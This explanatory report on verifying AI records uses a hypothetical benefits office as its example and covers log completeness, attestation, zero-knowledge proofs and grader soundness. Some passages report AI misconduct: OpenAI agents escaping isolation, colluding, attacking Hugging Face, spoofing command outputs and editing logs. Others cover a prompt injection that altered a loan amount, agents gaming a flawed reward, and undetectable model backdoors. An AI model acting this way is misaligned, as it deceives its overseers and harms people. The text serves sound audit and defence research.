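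That condition would fail on nights with few corrections. If the office trains on 30 corrections in six steps of five, there are about 9 × 10¹⁹ ways to divide the corrections among the steps. With six corrections in two steps of three, there are only 20. The office could calculate all 20 results before committing and choose corrections that make the model stricter in most of them. It should therefore postpone the update until it has enough corrections.

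If the office instead let the model write and grade new practice answers overnight, the data would not be complete before the draw, and the auditor would have to regenerate the answers too.

The memory test is little use to the office's auditor because Choi and colleagues sampled 1 per cent of very large segments, and 1 per cent of 30 corrections is less than one. But an update this small takes little compute to replay exactly, so the auditor can check every night's update instead of looking for suspicious ones. With exact replay, a nightly commitment and a public draw, the office can no longer rewrite the data in September, invent checkpoints or pick the order.

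The office can still put false corrections into the record before the evening commitment. Requiring caseworkers to sign their corrections would make that harder, but the office could still use only the corrections it likes. With thirty corrections, it has about a billion possible selections. The training rules should therefore require the program to use every signed correction exactly once. Even then, managers decide which of the day's thousand answers the caseworkers review. If managers send only the grants for review, every signed correction will change a grant to a refusal, and the model will learn to refuse more claims even though all the data is genuine.

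## Trust in the recorder

Every check so far, from the hash chain to the replay of a night's training, starts from what the recorder wrote down. If a refusal never entered the log, a caseworker cannot correct it and an auditor cannot replay it. These checks test whether anyone has changed the entries since the office committed to them (integrity), not whether the log contains every event of a stated kind (completeness). The office has to state that kind precisely, because a log of every claim the model decided can still omit the 49 trial runs that staff discarded before they kept the fiftieth.

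### Two offices with identical logs

Suppose two benefits offices publish byte-for-byte identical logs. Each log records 900 claims a day, with valid signatures, anchored heads and answers that replay correctly. The first office received only those 900 claims. The second received 1,000 a day and sent 100 of them through another server, which runs a stricter model and has no recorder.

No test of the logs can tell the two offices apart, because a test computes its result from the log and the two logs are identical. A stronger hash function or more witnesses would make no difference. Comparing copies exposes equivocation, but it doesn't help here because everyone holds the same log.

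If the office assigns the claim numbers, it can give the diverted claims a separate series to avoid a gap, such as a jump from 4418 to 4420, that would reveal them. The auditor needs information from outside the office, such as a count of the claims that arrived.

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit for their recorder of AI agents' actions. Deleting a whole batch of events breaks the link between the batches around it, but if an action bypasses the software that feeds the recorder, the batch closes without that action and the log shows no gap.

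### False entries, late entries and break-ins

A diverted claim leaves no entry in the log. Staff can also log a claim with false data, and that entry looks like any other. Suppose a claimant with one year of residence declares an income of 1,500. The two-weight model would approve her claim with a score of 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, but staff log the income as 1,800, and the model refuses her with a score of −0.1. An auditor who replays the entry gets the same refusal. Only her copy of the form, or someone else's record of her income, can expose the change.

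A late entry leaves more evidence. Suppose the office refuses a claim on 3 March and records no reason. On 20 March the claimant mentions that she has payslips, so staff add the reason "form incomplete" to the log and date it 3 March. The office has logged 2,000 events a day since 1 January, so the head it anchored on 3 March covers 124,000 events. The new entry is number 157,300, so it cannot have been in the log when that head was anchored. The auditor still can't tell whether the office was waiting to hear from her or had a technical fault. The logging rules should therefore set a deadline, after which a late entry counts as missing.

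Following Schneier and Kelsey, Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish entries written before an intruder takes full control of the recording machine from those written afterwards. The log can protect the earlier entries, but it cannot guarantee that the later ones are true.

Suppose the office anchors its log at 2:00 and 2:30, and an intruder takes over at 2:10. The entries up to 2:00 are safe. The intruder can rewrite entries made between 2:00 and 2:10, unless an outside copy exists or the machine used evolving keys for forward integrity. From 2:10 the intruder can invent entries, and the 2:30 anchor will preserve them. More frequent anchoring shortens the period in which earlier entries are exposed, but it does not prevent invented entries. The auditor also needs a source other than the log to learn when the break-in happened.

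An office under audit has controlled its own machine since the first entry, so if the tribunal doubts the office itself, none of the log is protected.

### Pairing each attempt with an outcome

One way to expose missing answers is to log each request before the model deals with it. Yamakawa (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, sets out a rule of this kind for high-risk AI systems, and for legal software in particular. The document is an individual internet draft with a printed expiry date of 3 September 2026. For each type of task, the entries must satisfy

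attempts = successes + denials + errors

Suppose the office logs 1,000 attempts on 3 March, with 990 answers, four denials (the software declined to answer) and five errors. These add up to 999, so one outcome is missing. Each outcome must also identify its attempt, because the totals would balance even if claim 4417 had two outcomes and claim 4418 had none. An attempt with no outcome after a grace period of at most five minutes counts as a violation.

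This makes it harder for an office to run the model and then leave out an answer it dislikes. But an office that can still rebuild the log can delete the attempt along with the answer. Yamakawa requires anchoring daily at the scheme's middle level and hourly at its top level, so the office would have up to a day or an hour, respectively, to do this. Requiring the office to send each attempt's digest to an outsider before running the model would remove that option.

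The draft also contains a loophole. When the grace period ends, the software may write an artificial time-out error to keep the count balanced. The office could suppress an unwelcome answer, wait five minutes for the time-out, and run the claim again. An auditor should therefore look for claims with several attempts and for days with unusually many time-outs.

The rule covers only requests that produced an attempt entry, so Yamakawa goes too far in describing it as a mathematical guarantee that prevents selective logging. The 100 claims on the second server add nothing to either side of the equation. Brömme adds the missing condition, that an independent source must define which events to expect. If the ministry's web portal gave every incoming form a consecutive number, the office would have to account for each one. The tribunal would then have to trust the portal's count and trust the office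 to accept no claims by any other route.

### Holding an action until its record is safe

A recorder that runs alongside a model can miss an action if the machine crashes after the action and before the entry. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that writes the entry first. Suppose the office lets its model propose payments. The system saves the proposal, the caseworker's approval and the verdict of the payment rules in a signed hash chain before it sends the payment request to the bank. If the machine crashes after the save, the system can resume from the saved entries on restart. The bank might receive the request twice, but it should not receive one that has no record.

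Arslan tested this by killing the program at each step of a set of sample tasks, 144 times in one mode and 81 in another. After every restart, the task reached the same result as an uninterrupted run. In a separate 72-hour test, killing the log writer 81,033 times did not damage the log's integrity. But in a drill where a standby copy of the log writer took over from the original on the same computer, the log lost one acknowledged entry in 40. An action could therefore go ahead and its record still disappear.

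Recording and checking each action adds little delay for an office with 1,000 claims a day. It added about 5 milliseconds when the system handled one task at a time, about 13 with eight tasks at once, and 66 with 256, well over the paper's limit of 25.

How firmly Janus controls an action depends on how the developer connects it. Janus can sit between the agent and its tools and hold each request until the record is safe. Or the agent's own program can request permission from Janus and then carry out the action itself, but that program can also act after a refusal. All the paper's tests with a real model used this second, weaker arrangement.

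In those tests, a model assessed 50 invented loan applications for a lender with a limit of €5,000. When its instructions left out the limit, the model approved six loans above it. A plain agent paid all six, while the agent under Janus paid none because a separate program checked the amounts. Arslan points out that the plain agent would also have paid none if it had used the same three-line check. Beyond that check, Janus added a signed record of each proposal and refusal, written before the decision took effect.

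A record made before an action can still be false. One loan application was for €40,000 but contained an instruction that made the model enter €4,000. Janus checks the amount the agent declares, so it treated this as a request for €4,000. The model assessing the loan declined it for another reason in that run, but Janus let the €4,000 payment through in a later run that approved every application.

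Arslan also found that an agent could obtain approval for an amount of 100 and then apply that approval to 1,000,000. Janus had tied the approval to the agent's attempt, not to the proposal, so the agent could change the amount while the caseworker was deciding. The audit program recomputed every verdict and found them all correct because each entry was valid on its own. Janus now ties an approval to the exact proposal, and an auditor of any such log should check that the executed amount matches the approved one.

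None of this affects the second server, whose claims never pass through Janus. The gate would be harder to avoid if someone else controlled it. For example, the ministry's portal could refuse to deliver any decision without an inclusion proof against a countersigned head. The office could still send refusals by post, so claimants would need to know that a decision delivered outside the portal is invalid.

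### Records kept by the other side

An office can leave a claim out of its own log, but it cannot remove the claim from the claimant's files. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general system built on this principle for networks of computers with different owners. Each computer keeps a secure log of the messages it sends and receives. Any other computer can request that log, replay it with a reference copy of the software, and check whether the replies were correct. Each computer also signs its messages, so if it misbehaves towards an honest one, it leaves evidence that its owner cannot disown. Countersigned receipts give the claimant similar evidence.

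The method works only if an honest party is affected. If the office passes claims to a contractor and both hide the exchange, outsiders see only the messages that reach them, and those may look correct. Haeberlen and colleagues also note that an unanswered message supports only suspicion, because a slow network can look the same as a computer that ignores messages. Replay also cannot show whether outside information was true. They give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Somebody would need a second station or a satellite image to catch the false report.

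In 2010, some of the same researchers introduced accountable virtual machines, which apply the idea to existing programs without rewriting them. The program runs inside a simulated computer that logs the inputs needed to repeat the run. Another party then replays the log with an agreed copy of the software. The owner can still run a second copy outside the simulated computer.

The tribunal can estimate how much is missing from the log by collecting decision letters from claimants and looking for each one there. The odds of finding a gap are the same as for random checks of a training run. If the office diverted one claim in ten at random, checking 22 letters would probably reveal this, but if it diverted only one in 1,000, checking 100 letters would reveal it less than 10 per cent of the time.

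This test fails if the office chooses the letters. It covers only claims that ended in a letter, so it cannot detect discarded trial runs or experiments that no claimant heard about.

### What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program a distant machine is running. It relies on a chip with a secret signing key that the owner is not supposed to be able to extract. At the benefits office, a check could work like this:

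1. When the recording machine starts, its hardware hashes the software it loads. The resulting digest is called the measurement.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the office cannot reuse an old reply.
3. The chip signs the measurement together with the random number.
4. The auditor checks the signature using the chip maker's certificate, then compares the measurement with the digest of a recorder program that the auditor has inspected.

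If staff had changed the recorder to skip some claims, the measurement would differ. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest adding attestation to their system in future. An auditor would then have to trust the chip and its key instead of trusting the operator to leave the recorder on. The auditor would also have to be sure that the inspected program has no flaw that lets claims through unlogged.

Attestation still can't rule out that another machine was running. Each signature comes from a machine that responded to the auditor, and a hidden server doesn't have to respond. An office with ten attested servers and one hidden server can return ten valid signatures without revealing the eleventh machine.

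The claimant's phone can narrow this gap by encrypting the form with a public key from the attested program. The program creates the key pair inside protected memory, and the chip's signature covers the public key. The office then cannot read the form until the program has decrypted and logged it, so every claim sent this way enters the log before anyone can divert it. The office can still run the decrypted form through a hidden model as often as it likes.

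WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta introduced in 2025, uses a similar check for AI features such as message summaries. Before sending messages, the phone compares the server's measurement with a ledger kept by a third party. This check is meant to keep the messages private, not to prove that a log is complete.

In 2025, academic researchers published attacks that let someone with physical access to a server extract its attestation keys and use them to make an ordinary machine appear to be running the approved program. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That may be acceptable to a customer who worries mainly about remote intruders, but it is much less reassuring to a tribunal, because the office under audit owns the building and the server. The tribunal would be safer if a third party with no interest in the claims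 housed the machine.

### Chips that record the training they do

The recorders described so far depend on the operator to send events to them. Shavit proposes putting the recorder inside the chips that do the training, so that it also captures runs the operator never declared. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the work and copy the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. The software would either keep a digest of the copy in memory that only it can write to, or sign the digest and send it to a trusted server. The moments have to be random, or the operator could load harmless weights just before each copy. An inspector would later ask for a training transcript that explains each digest.

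Shavit suggests about one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, a chip has a 95 per cent chance (1 − e⁻³) of saving at least one snapshot over 30 days. If a share q of the operator's chips spent those 30 days on a hidden run, inspecting a random chip exposes the run with probability 0.95q. This probability determines how many inspections are needed for a 90 per cent chance of detection.

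| Share of chips on the hidden run | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24 |
| 1% | 242 |
| 0.1% | About 2,400 |

The largest training runs are the easiest to catch because they need many chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could find a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide, which is fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

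The calculation holds only if inspectors know about every chip. An operator with an unregistered warehouse has the same advantage as the office with the second server. Shavit therefore proposes tracking chips from the few companies that make them, but admits that buyers already own hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features. Some chips would also need exemptions because they do other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody has a reliable way to tell that work from training.

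Shavit also accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. The inspections are meant to catch this too, since most such attacks leave damage that is hard to hide, but the inspectors must still trust whoever writes the chip's built-in software.

This design would do little to help the claimant. If a hidden update of the office's model took ten minutes on one chip, a snapshot every ten days would have about a one in 1,400 chance of catching it. Even a snapshot that caught the update would show only which weights were in memory, not which claims the model was deciding.

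### The records behind the Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave outside investigators a chance to test an AI company's records. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages through an internal software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators received extensive records, but the records had gaps.

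| Subject | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | About 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Activity lost when the agents' working environments were reset, and the ends of some transcripts |
| Timing | Approximate start and end times for each transcript | The times of individual actions, which they had to reconstruct |
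| The model behind most of the agents | Transcripts of its behaviour | The ability to run it themselves |

The Decoder reports that METR, where two of the investigators work, wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and to have complete transcripts or environments.

Wijk and colleagues used the board to measure the gaps in their transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. After allowing for missing parts of the transcripts, they estimated that they had captured a little over 90 per cent of it. This is the same test as looking for claimants' letters in the office's log, and it has the same limit, since an agent that never used the board would not appear in the sample.

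The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators saw no evidence that OpenAI had removed anything, but both of their main sources came from the company whose systems they were investigating. Hugging Face's own server logs could also provide a check, although the agents had broken into those servers too.

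Some entries were false when they were recorded. Agents had learned to replace part of the system that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Hashing and anchoring each transcript immediately would have preserved the false commands.

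Other agents realised that they could edit or delete the logs inside their own working environments. Some recognised that these logs were not the authoritative record, because OpenAI kept the transcripts elsewhere. Storing the transcripts out of the agents' reach protected old entries from deletion, but the recorder still got its information about which commands ran from software that the agents could change.

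## Trust in the verifier

Even if the benefits office's recorder produced a complete and accurate log, the claimant still depends on two judgements she cannot make herself. An auditor decides whether the log matches its digests and replays correctly. Months earlier, the grader decided which of the model's answers were right, and those verdicts shaped the weights of the model used to refuse her claim. A careful auditor can confirm that the office preserved the verdicts exactly and still not notice that they were wrong.

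### Who would audit the office

To check claim 4417 and the training behind it, an auditor needs the March weights, the caseworkers' corrections, and enough chips to rerun the work. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the auditor of a trained model could be a rival provider, or a non-profit with enough computing power for audits but not for a commercial training service. A rival has the chips and a motive to find fault, but the office would be reluctant to show it the weights. A charity that advises claimants also has a motive to find fault, but it may lack the chips, and the office has good reason not to give it other people's files.

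An auditor can also have a financial reason not to check carefully. In the scheme that Srivastava and colleagues describe, a judge can penalise the trainer for false training and the auditor for a false alarm, but neither penalty applies to an auditor who approves a false record. If the fee is 10,000 and an honest replay costs 8,000, an auditor who skips the replay and reports a pass saves the 8,000. If the office chooses and pays the auditor, a pass also makes the next contract more likely.

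The tribunal could itself appoint the auditor and set traps by altering one night in an old record and recomputing the digests. If one audit in 20 contains a trap and the auditor cannot tell which, skipping the replay is unprofitable once the penalty for missing a trap exceeds 160,000 (8,000 × 20).

The word "passed" tells the claimant little, because it could mean that the auditor recomputed the log head, replayed one letter, or replayed all 61 nights of training. The auditor's report should therefore list the digests the auditor started from, the parts rerun and who chose them, the differences tolerated, and every mismatch. A second auditor could then repeat the work, but the claimant, who cannot see the weights or the files, would still have to trust the auditors. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that repeating the computation does not let an outsider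 verify the result on their own.

### What a zero-knowledge proof states

A zero-knowledge proof would let the claimant check the computation herself without seeing the weights. For claim 4417, the office would prove this statement: "We know weights w and a salt r such that H(r ‖ w) is the digest we published in March, and the model with weights w produces this letter from this form and this seed." She sees the digest, form, seed and letter, but not the weights, the salt or any of the model's intermediate numbers.

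The office first rewrites the model as equations in whole numbers. If the two-weight model counts scores in hundredths and income in hundreds, its weights become a = 80 and b = 5. The office then has to prove that it knows values of a and b that match the commitment and satisfy these conditions:

u = a × 1, v = b × 17, z = u − v, and z is below zero

Here u is 80, v is 85 and z is −5, so the model refuses the claim. A language model needs far more equations. Most come from multiplying large tables of numbers, which produces very long sums. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the office shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

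The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the office claims that the secret numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. It has committed to the function g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, which gives those four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The office adds over y and sends s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 3 + 4x. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 7 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which s(5) = 23. The office sends t(y) = g(5, y) = 11 + y, and the verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 11 + 12 = 23.
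3. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, for which t(7) = 18. The office opens its commitment at that one point to show that g(5, 7) is 18.

If the office claimed a total of 11, it would have to send a false line in step 1, because the true one adds up to 10. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly has the wrong value at a random x. The office then has to defend that wrong value in the next step. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a very large prime, so the chance of picking the x where the lines cross is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The version above reveals something about the secret numbers, so a zero-knowledge version also masks the messages with random values.

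### What the proof assumes

The commitment has to be binding. Some systems rely on hash functions for this, and others on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, a standard problem in cryptography. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relies on discrete logarithms and estimates about 127 bits of security for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, so forging a commitment would take roughly 2¹²⁷ operations.

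The equations also have to describe the whole model. If the office's programmers forgot the condition v = b × 17, the office could use any v and every proof would still verify. Someone therefore has to check the equations, but they do not need to see the weights.

These systems prove facts about a copy of the model converted to integer or fixed-point arithmetic. If the office ran its model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic on 3 March, the proof shows what a close copy would have written. The two outputs could differ where the top tokens were nearly tied, so an office that plans to offer proofs should use the converted copy to answer claimants.

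### Current costs

An older figure makes proofs of training look hopeless. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues cited 22 minutes for proving one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, on a batch of 16 images. The figure describes a system called Kaizen, which Liang and colleagues list at 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, plus 218 seconds for the commitment. Its version of VGG-11 had about 10 million weights. Newer systems work with models hundreds of times larger. Xia and colleagues compiled these reported costs, of which the first dates from 2024:

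| What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Reported time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One A100 chip |
| A whole generated text | 270 million | One minute for 86 tokens | Ordinary processors |
| Generated text | 31 billion | One second for 53 tokens | One H100 chip |
| One fine-tuning step that changes a small set of added weights | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 chip |
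| A fine-tuning step of the same kind | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | Two to four chips |
| A model's score on 512 tokens of test text | 13 billion | 131 seconds | One A100 chip |

Xia and colleagues warn that the rows are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in security, number format and input length. The figure of 53 tokens a second comes from a vendor's blog post that was not peer reviewed. It needs independent confirmation, because it is about 20 times faster per token than the system in the first row, on a model more than twice as large.

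The faster fine-tuning figure comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). In its tests, a laptop verified the combined proof for 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds. However, the proving time is hard to judge without the model's size.

At the first row's speed, proving the office's thousand letters a day would occupy nine or ten chips around the clock. If the office keeps the weights and inputs, it can instead wait for an appeal and prove only the letter being appealed, which takes about a quarter of an hour.

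Proving the nightly updates may also be practical if the office changes only a small set of added weights. Xia and colleagues took 327 seconds to prove one such step on a model of 13 billion weights with an input of 2,048 tokens. If each update takes six steps, the 61 nights before 3 March involve 366 steps, which would take about 33 hours to prove. Proving each step required 45 gigabytes of memory, so a chip with 40 gigabytes could not do it. Proving a full pretraining run is still infeasible because each step changes every weight and may process millions of tokens.

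### Proving a model's score instead of its training

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by proving something else. Their title refers to a "proof of training", but the proof covers only how a finished model scores on a test:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and what score is acceptable.
2. The operator commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts, too late for the operator to tune the model to them.
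4. The operator runs the model on them and proves the score.

The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and anyone can verify it in less than half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks on artificial numbers, so a complete proof could take longer. For the larger models, some of the figures are estimates from fitted curves.

With this method, the tribunal could test the March model on a few hundred made-up claims without seeing its weights. The result would not show whether the office trained the model on invented refusals.

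According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an operator using a system called ZkAudit commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them with further proofs. Without opening anyone's file, the tribunal could find out how many of the corrections had changed a grant to a refusal. Liang and colleagues list ZkAudit as taking 328 seconds per training step for a model of only 3.5 million weights.

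### A perfect record of wrong verdicts

These proofs do not show that the grader is correct. On 3 March the grader correctly failed the model's refusal of claim 4418, and the nightly update lowered the income weight from 0.5 to 0.45. If a bug had made the grader record a pass instead, and a pass gives a gradient of zero, the running average would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 and the update would have lowered the weight only to 0.49.

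| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded verdict on claim 4418 | Fail | Pass |
| Digest of the verdict | Matches | Matches |
| Rerun of the grader | Fail again | Pass again |
| Replay of the update | 0.45, as recorded | 0.49, as recorded |
| Claimant's score the next morning (one year, 1,700) | 0.035: granted | −0.033: refused |

The auditor's rerun repeats the mistake because it uses the same program. A zero-knowledge proof would not catch the mistake, since it would prove only that the faulty program returned a pass. MathLedger, which Abdullah tested only with a stand-in grader, does not solve this problem either.

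A grader is unsound if it passes answers it should fail. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) documents a similar fault in an auditing program. The study logged small AI agents as they learned simulated control tasks, and a verifier replayed the logs. An early version of the verifier checked only whether the replay reproduced some overall statistics, so it could have missed differences in individual steps. Liu replaced it with one that required every step to match exactly.

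The benefits office could make the same mistake by having its grader compare totals. Suppose the model refuses claim 4420 and grants claim 4421, while the caseworkers decide the reverse. Each side has one refusal and one grant, so the totals match and the grader passes two wrong answers.

### What Lean's kernel checks

A proof checker greatly reduces the risk of unsoundness for questions that have a mathematical answer. Lean, which Abdullah plans to use, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A person, a search program or an AI model can look for a proof by any method. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules of logic. A bug in the search program can waste time, but it should not make the kernel accept an invalid proof. Because the kernel is small, experts can review it closely, and others can write separate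 programs to recheck the same proofs.

The kernel doesn't check whether the statement says what its author meant. Suppose the office wants a proof that its formula never gives a claimant a negative score, with r for years of residence and m for income in hundreds. Somebody writes:

∀ r m : ℕ, 0 ≤ 80 * r − 5 * m

The symbol ℕ means that r and m are natural numbers, which are never negative. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 80 − 85 is 0. The statement is true for every r and m, and the kernel accepts a short proof. A reader who expects ordinary subtraction will conclude that nobody can score below zero, although the claimant scored −5. If ℕ is replaced with ℤ, the integers, the statement is false, and her claim is a counterexample.

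Someone who relies on a theorem therefore has to read its definitions and conditions. If no claimant can meet a condition, such as an income both below 500 and above 1,000, the theorem holds whatever its conclusion. The reader should also look for added axioms, which the proof assumes without proving. Lean has a command that lists them. The office's log should contain the full statement, its definitions and axioms, and the version of Lean, because a recorded "pass" doesn't show which were used.

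Even a well-stated theorem about the formula doesn't show that the office's software follows the formula. A proof checker also can't settle most disputes at the benefits office, because they are about facts, such as whether the claimant earns 1,700.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A grader can also correctly apply a rule that rewards the wrong thing. Liu describes a game meant to make two agents communicate. One agent saw a number and sent a message, the other had to act on the message, and the reward depended on whether the number was odd or even. But one fixed pair of actions earned the highest reward in both cases. The agents settled on that pair, and their messages carried no information, though a log of the game would have shown genuine high rewards.

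Liu redesigned the game to reward only correct identifications, then shuffled the messages to test whether they mattered. Over six runs, the second agent was right 99.9 per cent of the time with the true message, 50.3 per cent with a shuffled one, and 50 per cent with none.

If caseworkers at the office reviewed only refusals, a model that granted every claim would never fail a review. The auditor could adapt Liu's test by swapping incomes among a set of test claims. If the model's decisions stay the same, they probably don't depend on income.

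Feedback from a model's own behaviour can also hide its mistakes. In another of Liu's experiments, a program derived rules from an agent's past actions and, during training, blocked every other action wherever a rule applied. Every 50 attempts, it updated the rules using behaviour that the rules had already restricted. On average, 68 per cent of the observations behind the final rules came from steps in which a rule had forced the action. The program never withdrew a rule. In the pole-balancing task, five of the eight agents did worse with the rules than without them, and three did better. All these runs passed the hash-chain and replay checks.

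### From an intact log to a claim about behaviour

Liu's main experiment tested how much an intact log reveals about what a model will do next. Liu trained eight agents, each with its own seed, on each of two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm upwards. The verifier repeated about 2.9 million recorded steps, and every one matched exactly. Liu did not test replay on different hardware.

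To compare the agents, Liu summarised their actions as rules. In CartPole, the program sorted each of four measurements into four ranges, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible situations. It recorded a rule if an agent had chosen the same action in a situation at least eight times and on at least 70 per cent of visits. The overlap between two agents is the number of rules they share divided by the number of distinct rules they have in total. Two agents with 100 rules each, 72 of them shared, have 128 distinct rules in total and an overlap of 72/128, or 0.56.

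Liu argues that "auditability" covers six separate properties, which the paper calls predicates, and that passing one says little about the others.

| Predicate | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Every hash chain and replayed step matched | Why the agent acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | The compressed log decoded exactly | What the agent learned |
| Rule coverage | The agents' pooled rules covered 98% of steps in a CartPole test and 96% in Acrobot | Whether the rules are right |
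| Behavioural agreement | Two CartPole agents chose the same action in 51.4% of new situations | Whether agents share a strategy |
| Composition quality | A policy built from the pooled rules scored 206 in CartPole, where four of the eight agents scored the maximum of 500 | Whether there is a better way to combine the rules |
| Value-model reliability | Estimates of future reward hardly varied, and policies based on them failed | Whether policies based on better estimates would work |

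The average overlap between CartPole agents was 0.56. Liu measured behavioural agreement for only one pair, whose overlap was 0.58. The two agents' rules gave the same action in all 77 situations that both rule sets covered, but on 10,000 new states the agents agreed only 51.4 per cent of the time, which is about chance level with two possible actions.

The two agents may have disagreed partly because each situation covers a wide range of states, so agents with the same rule can still act differently within it. They also differed greatly in ability, with one scoring the maximum of 500 and the other about 131. Two equally good agents might agree more often. The result is still a warning to auditors, because the overlap did not reveal this difference.

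The Acrobot results show that how the auditor runs the model also matters. During training, the agents chose actions partly at random, but in the tests they always took the action they rated highest. A policy built from the training actions scored −443, close to the minimum of −500. When Liu rebuilt the policy from the agents' highest-rated actions, it scored −142. An auditor should therefore test the office's model with the same sampling settings used for claimants' letters.

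The 51.4 per cent comes from two small tasks and one pair of agents, so it does not show how often two versions of the office's model would disagree. To find that out, the auditor has to test both versions on new claims. If 1,000 randomly chosen claims produce no unexplained refusal, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar claims would. This test does not protect against someone who knows which unusual input makes the model misbehave.

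### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide such behaviour from any realistic test. Suppose the benefits office pays a contractor to train a model that only grants or refuses claims. The contractor wants to sell claimants a few digits that guarantee approval when added to their forms.

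One construction uses digital signatures and works on any classifier. The contractor adds a check that changes the model's answer if certain unimportant digits on the form contain a valid signature. An auditor who can only submit forms and read the answers cannot feasibly find a form on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who buys a working form can't use it to make another. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't cover an auditor who can inspect the model's internals.

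The stronger construction covers that auditor for two simple kinds of model: Random Fourier Features, which transforms the input using random numbers and trains a classifier on the result, and a neural network with a single hidden layer. The contractor runs the prescribed training program on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers. Roughly speaking, the altered numbers share a secret direction, and a small change to the input in that direction changes the model's answer. An auditor with the weights and all the training data cannot feasibly tell this model from an honest one. For Random Fourier Features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the neural network, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a particular kind of hidden pattern in random data.

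An exact replay using the contractor's recorded random numbers does not expose this backdoor, because the training did produce those weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers generate them jointly. The public draw proposed for the nightly updates would serve the same purpose if it also set the random numbers used to train the first checkpoint. An office that buys its first checkpoint does not have this protection. Verified training also does not help much if the contractor also designs the training program, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge.

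They also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. They showed that the signature-based version can survive further training. Adding random noise to the input can work, but only if the defender knows how large a change the backdoor uses. The office could apply the same idea by rounding incomes and deleting unnecessary digits before the model reads the form, but the contractor might then hide the signature in something the office keeps, such as the wording of an answer.

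*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the 2022 constructions are hidden only from efficient algorithms, and studies backdoors that would stay hidden from someone with unlimited computing power. It also describes a 2024 extension to some language models, which relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a much stronger cryptographic assumption.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger through ordinary training, an auditor who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it the same way. The attacker can't use this method to install a trigger that is too hard to learn from examples. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to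 9 billion weights, the attack and the auditor's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, and both failed when it depended on a cryptographically hard rule.

This does not contradict the 2022 result, because Kaneko excludes tampering with the random numbers and direct changes to the weights. At the benefits office, exact replay and the public draw would guard against both. If the auditor has also checked the training program, a backdoor would have to come from the training data. Kaneko's method could then recover a trigger planted through false labels, though not necessarily one planted through specially designed inputs. But the method needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor who has never seen a doctored form does not have.

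## Legal duties to keep AI records and what a committed log adds

An auditor can check the March records only if the office still has them. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs, but it does not require a hash chain, a signature or an outside copy. Other laws determine what a court may infer from a timestamp and when the office must delete personal data.

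### What the AI Act requires the office to log

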